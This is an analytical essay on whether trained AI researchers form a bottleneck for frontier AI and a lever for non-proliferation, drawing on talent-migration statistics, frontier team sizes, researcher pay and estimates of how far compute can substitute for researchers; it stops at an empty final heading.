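# Trained Researchers as a Bottleneck for Advanced AI: Education, Migration and Non-Proliferation

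## What would make trained people a bottleneck for advanced AI?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. Their researchers often have a degree from one of a few universities, followed by some years at one of a few laboratories. Governments that want to limit who else can build frontier models have so far mostly restricted access to chips. But building the models also takes trained people, and a state that hosts these universities and laboratories might try to decide who can train there. How much control that would give it depends on what trained people contribute to a model and on who else could train them.

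*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute. Data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for training it. Compute is the processing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips, used to train the model and later run it. People are needed for all three, to gather the data, devise the algorithms and operate the training.

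The mix of compute and labour changes as development proceeds. During pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training, which refines the model for use, takes less compute but a great deal of labour. Some of that labour is labelling data and rating answers, so the amount of labour is a poor guide to how many researchers a developer needs. The data, specialised labour and compute for a leading system built from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars in total.

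An input is a bottleneck if it is so scarce and so hard to replace that its supply limits output. It is also a leverage point if some actor can give or deny others access to it without unacceptable harm to itself. Trained people could easily be a bottleneck without any actor being able to cut off others' access to them.

### What spreads when a capability spreads

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to states or groups that did not have it, and non-proliferation is the effort to prevent or slow it. Both terms come from nuclear weapons, which depend on a scarce material that can be guarded. A capability is harder to guard because whoever passes it on still has it. In *AI governance challenges part 3*, published by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), Bengüsu Özcan defines AI proliferation as the rapid spread of advanced models through free access, leaks or theft, and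 calls it irreversible. Her example is Meta's language model LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites.

Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough compute can run and adapt these open-weight models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes weights as non-rival, meaning that one person's use takes nothing from another's, and as hard to recall once released. Developers can also gain capabilities more cheaply through distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation can speed up proliferation even when the teacher's weights are secret, though it cannot directly advance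 the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy.

A group with copied weights can run a frontier model and still have no idea how to train its successor. Limits on training people affect the ability to build models but do very little to stop the spread of copies. This may be why *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) divides non-proliferation into tracking chips, securing weights and keeping dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors, with no separate heading for people.

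Building advanced AI takes both explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and copy, such as a bread recipe or, in AI, papers, designs and code. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice or from a practitioner, and that is hard to pass on in writing. For example, a baker can tell from the feel of the dough when to stop kneading, and an apprentice learns this by working alongside the baker. If everything a frontier developer knew were explicit, a rival could learn it by reading, without needing the developer's people.

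Explicit knowledge is not always public, though. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, finds that developers released 80 of 95 notable models from 2025 without the training code. Outsiders could copy that code in minutes if they had access to it. A researcher who moves to a new employer may therefore know things that are easy to write down but that nobody outside the old company has read.

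### Where people study and where they learn the craft

Discussions of AI talent often conflate concentration in the universities where future researchers earn their degrees with concentration in the organisations where they can work on a frontier model. These may be different institutions, and may even be in different countries.

Industry produced 87 of those 95 models, academia produced one, and the rest came from collaborations and other bodies. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that selects models by judgement, using criteria such as advancing the state of the art or high citation rates. It is therefore not a complete count, and many of the 95 are not frontier models. Still, with one academic model in a year, a doctoral student can learn the theory of machine learning at a university but has little chance of taking part in a large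 training run there. Alibaba's models also show that some people already get this practical experience in China.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) traces the careers of about 60 leading figures across some 40 organisations. Google Brain, formerly one of Google's AI research groups, appears as the main training ground between 2013 and 2022. Ilya Sutskever went from there to co-found OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah also worked there, moved to OpenAI and then helped to found Anthropic. However, Fletcher and Khan selected people in key leadership roles, and the founders of famous companies may well have closer ties to one another than the hundreds of engineers who work for them.

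A broader measure gives a less extreme picture. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) measures how unevenly new staff were spread across US firms, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every firm takes in the same number and approaches 1 when one firm takes in everybody. AI hiring had become more concentrated over time, but in 2022 its coefficient was 0.812, still below the 0.872 for other staff. Firms that had already taken in many AI workers attracted more than their proportional share of new ones, yet the firms at the centre of the network of job moves kept changing. The study covers all AI workers, and hiring among frontier laboratories may be more concentrated. But a policy that relies on today's few companies remaining the only places to learn frontier AI work assumes more stability than the wider market has had.

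### Five conditions for a leverage point

For training to be a leverage point, all of the following must hold.

1. Frontier developers need trained people and cannot easily replace them.
2. The people are slow to train.
3. Few places can train them.
4. Those places can exclude others.
5. Exclusion costs the target more than it costs the excluder.

Trained people would be a bottleneck only if training them took years and few countries could do it. If researchers take six years to train but forty countries can train them, a student whom one country turns away can go to another.

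Whether people are hard to replace is in dispute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to growth in training compute, and only modestly to techniques particular to one developer. If that is right, a rival with enough chips could make considerable progress with merely competent people. However, the analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem in explicit steps before answering, and it uses a limited set of benchmarks. Sastry and colleagues also point out that the inventors of the transformer, the design behind most current models, contributed a new idea while using about as much data and compute as others already had. Theft could also reduce the need for trained people. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes attackers who steal critical AI software and use it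 to build stronger systems without first developing a skilled workforce.

The time it takes to train researchers matters because the field moves fast. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power behind notable models has grown roughly 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a developer held back by two years would face rivals using about eleven times as much. But slow training also delays the effect of any restriction. If a state stops admitting doctoral students this autumn, people who have already graduated are unaffected, and the number of new graduates falls only in the year when the excluded students would have finished.

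Sastry and colleagues rate talent as medium for concentration of supply, medium for excludability, and low for ease of quantifying it. The difficulty of measuring talent makes it hard to know whom to exclude. A state that wants to keep out the few students who will one day matter has to recognise them at 22, and even for established scientists the usual measures, such as citation counts, vary by field and favour older researchers. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds a requirement drawn from export cartels, which work only when the members control something that nobody else can get without them. To meet that requirement for training, every country with a good enough university or laboratory would have to act together.

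How much exclusion achieves therefore depends on the next-best option. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* shows this for model weights. Suppose a model is worth *q* to anyone who has it, and its developer withholds it. Let *p* be the chance that a privileged group finds a substitute by a certain date, and *r* the chance that a poorer group does. The expected gap between them is then *q* × (*p* − *r*). If *p* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.6, which are invented values, the gap is 0.3*q*. If *r* rises to 0.9, the gap disappears, however strictly the developer guards the original. Much the same applies to teaching, where a student rejected by one university loses only the difference between that university and the best one that admits them.

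A country that excludes foreign researchers can easily underestimate the harm to itself. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users, so it switched the models off for everyone. That rule restricted the use of models. Universities and employers know who their students and staff are, but they also depend on them, and most of the harm from excluding people would come from that dependence.

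### Counting researchers

A simple equation shows what exclusion can and cannot change. For any country:

researchers next year = researchers this year + home graduates + returnees + foreign recruits − leavers

A hypothetical country has 1,000 researchers. In a year it gains 150 graduates from its own universities, 30 returnees (nationals who trained or worked abroad and came back) and 20 foreign recruits, while 50 researchers leave. It ends the year with 1,000 + 150 + 30 + 20 − 50 = 1,150 researchers, a growth of 15%. If other states stopped all 30 returnees from coming back and nothing else changed, it would end with 1,120, and growth would fall to 12%. It could close the gap by raising its home graduates from 150 to 180.

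The assumption that nothing else changed is generous. Suppose the 30 returnees were among 100 students who went to one host country, and the other 70 stayed there. The stay rate (the share of foreign-trained people who remain in the country that trained them) is then 70%, and the return rate (the share who go back to their country of origin) is 30%. Had the host refused all 100, it would have denied their home country 30 researchers and itself 70. Some of those refused would have studied at home instead. If 30 of them qualified there and stayed, the home country would be back at 1,150, though perhaps with some loss in quality. The case for exclusion is much stronger where the return rate is high and the universities at home are weak.

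Statistics seldom cover every term. Stanford HAI reports net flow (arrivals minus departures), which does not separate returnees, foreign recruits and leavers, and does not cover China. The 12-month rolling average for the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, compared with a stock of 220,520 "top AI authors and inventors". A group that large must consist mostly of people who have never worked on a frontier model. Many talent studies instead count top-tier researchers, meaning people with papers accepted at a selective AI conference. That group is narrower, but a conference paper does not prove that someone can build a frontier model, and some people who can may publish nothing.

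### Where a state can act

A state can intervene at three places in a researcher's career: admission to study, access to knowledge at work, and departure.

Admission is the most familiar of these measures. Sastry and colleagues hold that civil liberties such as privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how far a state may govern talent, but they list granting or refusing student and work visas among the sometimes contentious exceptions. In the equation, when other countries refuse to admit a country's students, fewer graduates return to it several years later, and more students may graduate at home.

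Workplace restrictions apply to qualified people who are already in the country. Under its "deemed export" rule, US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. An employer may therefore need a licence before showing certain designs to a foreign employee. This rule could leave every number in the equation unchanged, because it affects what people know. It is also the only one of these controls aimed directly at the craft that researchers learn inside companies.

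Exit controls are a state's last chance to act before researchers leave. They require certain people to get permission before travelling or moving abroad. A country where foreign researchers work could use them to stop those researchers taking their knowledge home, and a country that fears losing its own researchers could use them to reduce how many leave. In both cases, the controls affect only people still in the country, and anyone who expects them has a reason to leave before they take effect.

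## Where are leading AI researchers trained, and where do they work?

Most public statistics on the movement of AI researchers trace back to the Global AI Talent Tracker. MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank of the Paulson Institute, compiled it for 2019 and 2022 using data on researchers who wrote conference papers. Two other groups have since done similar analyses for 2025. Between 2019 and 2025, China went from employing about one in nine of these researchers to employing more of them than the United States.

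### How the tracker works

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the most selective conferences in machine learning. It accepted 21.6% of submitted papers in 2019 and about 26% in 2022. MacroPolo calls researchers with accepted papers "top-tier" and considers them roughly the top 20% of the field.

MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a random sample of 175 papers with 675 authors for 2019, and 186 papers with 867 authors for 2022. MacroPolo searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources for the countries where each author earned a first degree, completed or was pursuing their highest degree, and currently worked or studied. It uses the country of the first degree as a proxy for the author's origin.

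The computer scientist Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took his doctorate in Hong Kong and now has tenure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. MacroPolo counts Hong Kong as part of China, so its method would classify him as Chinese by origin and graduate school, and American by workplace. Someone who left China at 18 for an American university and stayed would count as American on all three. The method is a sensible way to find out where people trained, but it poorly predicts whom a visa rule would affect because visas depend on nationality.

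MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, about what 186 independent draws would produce. The 867 authors add little precision because co-authors often share an employer. If both rounds have that margin, chance is an unlikely explanation only for changes of about 10 points or more between them.

### From 2019 to 2022

American institutions employed nearly 60% of top-tier researchers in 2019, compared with 10.6% for China and 10.2% for Europe, according to MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020). These figures include graduate students, who count as working where they study.

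The authors' first degrees were distributed very differently, with 29% from China, 20% from the United States and 17% from Europe, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The American lead came from graduate school. Most of the foreign researchers working in the United States had first arrived as graduate students, and more than 60% of the top-tier students there had a first degree from another country, including 32% with one from China. MacroPolo found that 88% of Chinese researchers who had completed graduate study in the United States had stayed, while 10% had returned to China.

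MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) shows that the share of leading AI researchers with first degrees from China rose to 47% between 2019 and 2022. The share working in China rose to 28%, while the share working in the United States fell to 42%. Each of these shares changed by well over 10 points. Researchers also became less mobile, with 42% working outside their home country in 2022, 13 points fewer than in 2019. Nearly all the Indian-educated authors in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, but a fifth of those in the 2022 sample were working in India.

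There is less data for comparing graduate school choices. The great majority of non-Americans with a US doctorate still stayed in the US in 2022. But Sheehan and Zhuang point out that the second round gives no figure for how many Chinese graduates chose a graduate school at home. It reports only that more were staying in China.

Meanwhile, the United States came to depend more on the Chinese-educated researchers it did attract. They made up 27% of top-tier researchers at US institutions in 2019 and, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38% in 2022. The combined share of American- and Chinese-educated researchers rose from 58% to 75%.

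### The 2025 conference

The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 random papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. In Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China tracked 10,280 of the conference's 25,677 authors and recorded where each was working the following year. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* notes that this depended on authors keeping a structured online profile of their education and job, so Carnegie's sample is larger than The Economist's but not random.

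| Share of NeurIPS authors (%) | 2019 | 2022 | 2025, random papers | 2025, authors with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29 | 47 | 51 | 57 |
| Working in China | 11 | 28 | 37 | 41 |
| Working in the United States | 59 | 42 | 32 | 34 |
| Still in China, among those with a first degree there | 34 | 58 | 68 | 69 |

The two counts for 2025 differ by six points on first degrees. The choice of sample matters for older years too. Carnegie's count of the 2022 conference put the United States at 46.4%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, while MacroPolo's put it at 42%. It would be unwise to read much into a gap of a few points. But both 2025 counts put China ahead as a workplace, and they almost agree on how many Chinese-educated researchers stay there.

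In an interview reported in InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), Ma attributes the higher retention partly to a strong home industry, where pay is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's. He also points to conditions that push researchers away from the United States, likely including entry barriers.

NeurIPS had 9,617 authors in 2022 and 25,677 in 2025. If the authors whom Carnegie tracked are typical, the number working in the United States roughly doubled, from about 4,500 to 8,800, even though their share fell. The number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,400. The number of Chinese-educated authors working outside China also rose, from about 1,900 to 4,600, although a larger proportion stayed in China. Many of those who leave still choose the United States, where the Chinese-educated share of researchers rose by another four points, according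 to InfoCom. Some of this growth occurred because the conference accepted more papers, 5,290 in 2025 compared with 2,671 in 2022, and the label "top-tier" may mean less than it did.

Hindustan Times also reports that 97% of the authors working in China had trained there, compared with 34% of those working in the United States. "Trained" refers only to the first degree, so the 97% would include Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and returned to China to found the AI company Moonshot.

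The Economist's figures give a rough idea of how many others have followed that route. About three-fifths of the authors with a Chinese first degree continued their studies in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The Economist found that 28% of those who took graduate degrees abroad had returned by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. If the other two-fifths all went abroad for graduate school, about 11 of every 100 Chinese-educated authors left and came back. Since 68 of every 100 now work in China, roughly one in six of those 68 has a foreign graduate degree. The true proportion is probably a little lower, because some of the two-fifths may have no graduate degree.

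Foreign graduate schools could have turned away only that sixth of the group. The return rate was less than half as high in 2019, when China also had far fewer researchers who had trained entirely at home. A larger share of Chinese students now return after studying abroad, but China needs them less.

### Concentration by university

Training is much more concentrated by country than by university. Tsinghua was the most common place for top-tier researchers to have taken their first degrees in both 2019 and 2025, but it accounted for only 4% of the 2025 authors, according to The Economist. MIT, the leading American university, accounted for 1%. Nine of the ten largest sources were in China, but because none was larger than Tsinghua, the ten together supplied at most about 40% of the authors.

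Workplaces are somewhat similar. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 859 authors at Tsinghua, 607 at Peking University and 550 at Google, then five more Chinese institutions with 439 to 517 each. The six mainland Chinese institutions with the most authors account for about 28% of the 12,046 authors based in the country. A foreign government trying to cut off collaboration with China's leading universities would have to name dozens of them to cover most of those authors.

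The leading institutions have changed quickly. In 2022, the United States was home to 60% of the leading institutions in MacroPolo's ranking, and only two Chinese universities were among Carnegie's ten largest workplaces. By 2025, five Chinese universities were on Carnegie's list, with Peking and Tsinghua in front. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that ETH Zurich and Oxford had dropped out of the leading group. Such rankings are sensitive to how compilers assign researchers to institutions. For NeurIPS 2025, AI World, a site that maps AI activity, used the affiliations authors entered when registering on the conference's review platform. It has since adopted a method it considers more robust.

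Among universities, Stanford HAI credits Tsinghua and Stanford with 26 notable models each since 2014, and Carnegie Mellon with 25. These counts are probably a better guide to where students have helped build models than the size of an undergraduate programme. But companies now build nearly all notable models, so the counts mostly reflect earlier years.

### Who stayed in the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 2019 sample to track individual researchers, which comparing one conference with another cannot do. The sample included exactly 100 researchers with first degrees from China who were then at US institutions. In late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 were at Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were elsewhere.

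A sample of 100 is large enough to rule out a mass return. If these people were typical, the true share who remained in the United States is between about 79% and 92%, and an average of a little over 2% left each year. The sample is too small to show much about subgroups, such as whether recent graduates left more often than professors.

This sample also cannot predict what new students will do, because everyone in it had already come to the United States and published at a leading conference. Some were still students in 2019, but others were in mid-career or later, and settled people move less. By 2025, 41 of the 87 worked for US companies, 40 were professors and 6 were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Most stayed despite the restrictions and suspicion of the years after 2018, but a student in Beijing who is choosing a graduate school has no American job or laboratory to give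 up.

Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang, started Moonshot, which has raised more than a billion dollars and publishes the Kimi series of open-weight models. He counts the same as anyone else in a return rate. For non-proliferation, the few people who can organise a laboratory may matter more than the rate, and this sample is too small to show much about how often such people leave.

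### Arrivals and the existing workforce

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Visa policy may be one of several causes.

The two percentages are probably falls in net flow, although Stanford HAI does not say so explicitly. The wording suggests gross inflow, meaning everyone who arrived, but the chapter measures mobility as net flow and does not chart arrivals separately. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) also places the same percentages beside what appears to be the net-flow chart. If they are falls in net flow, the 2025 value of 26.0 implies values of about 130 in 2024 and 236 in 2017.

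A small change in arrivals or departures can cause a large percentage fall in net flow. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive in one year and 870 leave, for a net flow of 130. If 896 arrive the next year and 870 leave again, the net flow is 26, a fall of 80%, although arrivals have fallen by only about 10%. Net flow would also fall to 26 if arrivals stayed at 1,000 and departures rose to 974. These gross figures are invented, but they show that the 80% fall need not mean that four out of five newcomers have stopped coming.

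The data come from Zeki, a company that compiles career histories from public sources. The appendix to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Zeki's pool as 658,000 people who have contributed to AI research, data repositories or new models. They work in companies and universities in 21 countries. China is not one of them, so the figures are a poor guide to movement between China and the United States, which matters most to American policy.

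Some people are also slow to update their profiles. When a career history has a gap at the end, Zeki carries the last known country of residence forward to the present. A researcher who moved in autumn 2025 but has not updated her profile is still counted in her old country, and averaging over 12 months does not correct this. Late updates hide both departures and arrivals, so they tend to pull the newest net figure towards zero. Some of the fall in the last year may disappear once people update their profiles.

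Even if the whole fall is real, the American workforce is not necessarily shrinking, because it grows as long as more researchers enter than leave, even when the inflow slows. If Zeki's series is monthly, as a 12-month average suggests, a net inflow of 26.0 adds about 312 people a year to a workforce of 220,520, or 0.14%. At the 2022 peak of 324.6, it would have added nearly 3,900, or about 1.8%. Migration still enlarged the workforce very slightly in 2025, and home graduates added to that growth.

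Sheehan and Zhuang measured how well the United States keeps the people it already has, while Stanford HAI measured how many more it is gaining from abroad. A country can do well on the first measure and badly on the second for years, because today's professors and senior engineers arrived long ago. The loss shows up later, when they retire or move and there are fewer younger people to replace them. For a state that hopes to use training as leverage, the inflow matters more, because the state can refuse to teach only those students who still want to come.

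### What conference counts miss

NeurIPS data cover only researchers who publish there, and incentives to publish vary between countries and employers. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences for promotion, and that a culture of open models may encourage them to publish. Leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. Conference counts may therefore overstate China's share of the people who can build a frontier model. In 2025 China had more NeurIPS authors than the United States, but Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China.

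Broader counts have the opposite weakness, because they include many people far from the frontier. Digital Science, a data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. Students make up 47% of the Chinese total, compared with about 30% in the West.

Evidence from inside the closed laboratories is scarce and conflicting. The Economist looked up 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5 (2025) and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, about 35% have a Chinese first degree. The gap might mean that frontier laboratories hire proportionally fewer Chinese-educated researchers, but the 483 also include marketing, design and management staff. But half the people on a leaked list of the first researchers at Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory reportedly came from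 China.

Engineers who run training clusters, repair failed runs or prepare data may never appear as authors. If their work limits a new developer, the tracker measures the wrong people. LinkedIn and conference programmes cannot show how good these engineers are or how many a rival would need to hire.

The tracker also has no column for training inside companies. Before Kaiming He moved to the United States, he worked at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, where he and his colleagues wrote the paper on deep residual learning, a method for training neural networks with many layers. The paper is the most cited of this century by *Nature*'s count. His record in the tracker would list two universities in China and one in America, but not Microsoft.

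## How many people does a frontier model need, and what can replace them?

OpenAI credited 483 people for GPT-5, out of a workforce that Wilkins puts at 4,000 for 2025 in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much*. A new developer could not use either figure as a hiring target, because most of the 4,000 and some of the 483 did not build the model.

### Counting the team

A credits list overcounts because it gives someone who tested the model for a week the same single line as the person who decided how to train it. It can also undercount by omitting the engineers who keep the chips running, former employees whose code the new model still uses, and outside researchers whose published methods the company adopted. A company may also leave names off if it worries about recruiters.

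Adding up the lists of several companies introduces another error, because people who move between them can be counted twice. Cheng Ye'an was a core contributor to GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. This year he joined Moonshot and became an author of the technical report on its K3 model, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the market for AI staff. Estimates for the whole field have similar problems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that Ho and Whitfill estimated research labour by counting the distinct authors who had published in a field, which gives a leading researcher and a first-year student equal weight.

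Recruiters instead count the people who could run the project. A headhunter quoted in the 华尔街见闻 article said that about 200 people in all of China could lead large-scale pre-training. ByteDance's list of core researchers to pursue in 2024 had a few hundred names, according to a member of its personnel department. Another recruiter, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), estimates that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training. Dividing 200 people among 12 companies gives about 17 each, which is similar to the number of people at each large company who earn more than 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) a year, put at 10 to 20 by a third headhunter.

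These numbers come from recruiters, who benefit if their candidates seem rare. The best-paid 10 to 20 may also include people who have never led a pre-training run. But the estimates suggest a frontier developer needs perhaps a few dozen people who can direct the work, several hundred who contribute to a given model, and a larger organisation around them.

The group of leaders is small partly because few people have had the chance to practise on large clusters. Chinese recruiters look for experience of training on 10,000 chips, which only a few companies and laboratories can offer. In 2024, experience with 1,000 chips was already scarce, and investors sought out Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who had used more than 4,000. If a country builds more large clusters, more of its engineers will learn to run them, and foreign universities cannot prevent this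 in China by refusing Chinese students.

A government could monitor a list as short as 200 names, but almost all of them would be experienced staff who have already trained, so it is too late for universities to refuse them admission.

### Pay and the value of a position

If people who can direct a training run are scarce, their pay should rise as companies compete for them. In July 2025, news reports claimed that Meta was offering leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million to join its new superintelligence laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly confirmed that Meta was making offers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the offers were real and cheap compared with the value these researchers create. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

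Pay is also high below that level. Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* lists base salaries of up to $685,000 for research scientists, taken from US federal filings. Stock awards are extra, and averaged $1.5 million per OpenAI employee in 2025, according to Wilkins. That average appears to include account managers as well as researchers, so it partly reflects how much investors value the company. In Israel, AI researchers earn up to 90,000 shekels a month plus options, according to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026).

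华尔街见闻 reports that ordinary researchers in China now consider 2 million yuan a year the acceptable minimum, double the figure a year ago, and that a few people at each company receive more than 100 million. ChinaTechNews puts top packages at only 20 million. Neither outlet bases its figure on company accounts, so the reported rise in pay is more reliable than the figures for top packages.

Huxiu's *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, offers a rival explanation, that employers pay for the value of the resources a person directs. A frontier training run costs more than $100 million. A researcher who makes it more efficient may save tens of millions in compute, while a badly chosen setting that makes it fail may waste as much in electricity and wear on the chips. Reported pay of 8 million yuan for a new graduate, which no company has confirmed, would be 0.015% of the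 52.78 billion yuan that the technology company Tencent invested in a single quarter. On this account, the premium comes with the position, and it will move elsewhere if another input becomes the tightest constraint.

The two explanations fit together, because a company's compute spending sets the most it would be willing to pay a researcher, and scarcity determines how much of that the researcher can obtain. Suppose a researcher can make a training run 2% more efficient. That is worth $200,000 to a company that spends $10 million on compute and $20 million to one that spends $1 billion, so pay can rise a hundredfold without the skill becoming any rarer. But if a thousand other people could deliver the same 2%, no employer would have to pay close to $20 million for it.

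Salaries are therefore poor evidence of how much a country with few chips would gain from one more expert. The same person would have fewer chips to work with there, and might be worth a small fraction of what Meta would pay.

High pay has not kept teams together either. Huxiu cites a count by People in AI in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. At Anthropic, the number of researchers grew by about 150%, and their median tenure was 0.8 years. A developer can evidently stay at the frontier with mostly recent arrivals, at least if it can hire people who already have experience. Rivals have hired such people from ByteDance. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left the company's Seed model team in the past year and that about 30 of them went to Tencent. DeepSeek, by contrast, has relied on a more stable core team.

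### Trading researchers for compute

Whether a country can make up for missing researchers with more chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another while output stays the same. Workers and excavators have a high elasticity of substitution because builders can often replace several workers with one excavator. Drivers and taxis have a low one because a second taxi is of little use to a firm with one driver.

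Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research with a standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*F* is the effective amount of research effort, *K* is the compute used for research, and *L* is the labour of researchers. The formula takes a kind of weighted average of compute and labour. The weight *γ* (gamma) sets the importance of compute relative to labour, and the elasticity *σ* (sigma) determines how far more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The two are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case the scarcer input limits research effort. At exactly 1, the formula reduces to K^γ × L^(1−γ).

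Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of each of two inputs, weighted equally, and produces 100 units of research. It then loses half its researchers.

| Elasticity (σ) | Research after losing half the researchers | Compute needed to get back to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 73 | 1.6 times as much |
| 1 | 71 | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 67 | No finite amount is enough |
| Close to 0 | 50 | No finite amount is enough |

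The immediate loss is fairly similar in the first three rows, which differ mainly in whether the laboratory can recover by buying chips. If the elasticity is 2.58, the laboratory needs 62% more compute to recover, but at 0.5 even an enormous cluster brings it only close to its old output. A state that restricts the movement of researchers would therefore have much more lasting influence when the elasticity is low.

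Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest combination of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. Such a company should use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and the size of the increase gives the elasticity. If *σ* were 2.58, a 10% rise in relative wages would increase compute per employee by about 28%.

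Their first model gave this figure, 2.58. Compute had become far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had bought much more of it per employee. This evidence suggests that chips are a good substitute for researchers.

In the second model, researchers need to test ideas on models near the size of the best ones, so each test takes more compute as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced the quantity of compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it allows, which is research compute divided by the compute of a full training run, times a factor for how well small tests predict large ones. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, researchers and experiments cannot substitute for each other at all.

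So the same 27 observations, one for each company and year, support opposite conclusions. One reason to prefer the second model is that adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the elasticity, which should not have happened if the first model were correct. But the data for the second model are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes in advance the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong.

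Other work has not settled the matter. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of 1 in its main analysis and tested other values. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that no good estimate exists for AI research, and that inputs elsewhere in the economy are commonly complements. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that compute and algorithms improved together, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from researchers. The transformer, for example, brings large gains at high levels of training compute but relatively small ones at low levels, so a brilliant team with few chips might not have noticed how good it was.

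In practice, labs can still trade off researchers' skill against compute. Careful researchers can save compute by choosing better experiments, learning to predict the result of a full-size run from a test one-thousandth the size, or looking for improvements that need no large experiment. A team with spare chips can make up for missing expertise by trying ten settings when an expert would have known which one to pick.

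All these estimates treat labour as uniform, which is their greatest weakness for the control of training. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts do not even separate researchers from operations staff. An elasticity of 2.58 would mean that the companies could replace some of their average employees with chips. But all four companies in the sample already employed people who had led a large training run, so the estimate does not show that a country could replace its only ten such people.

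### AI systems as researchers

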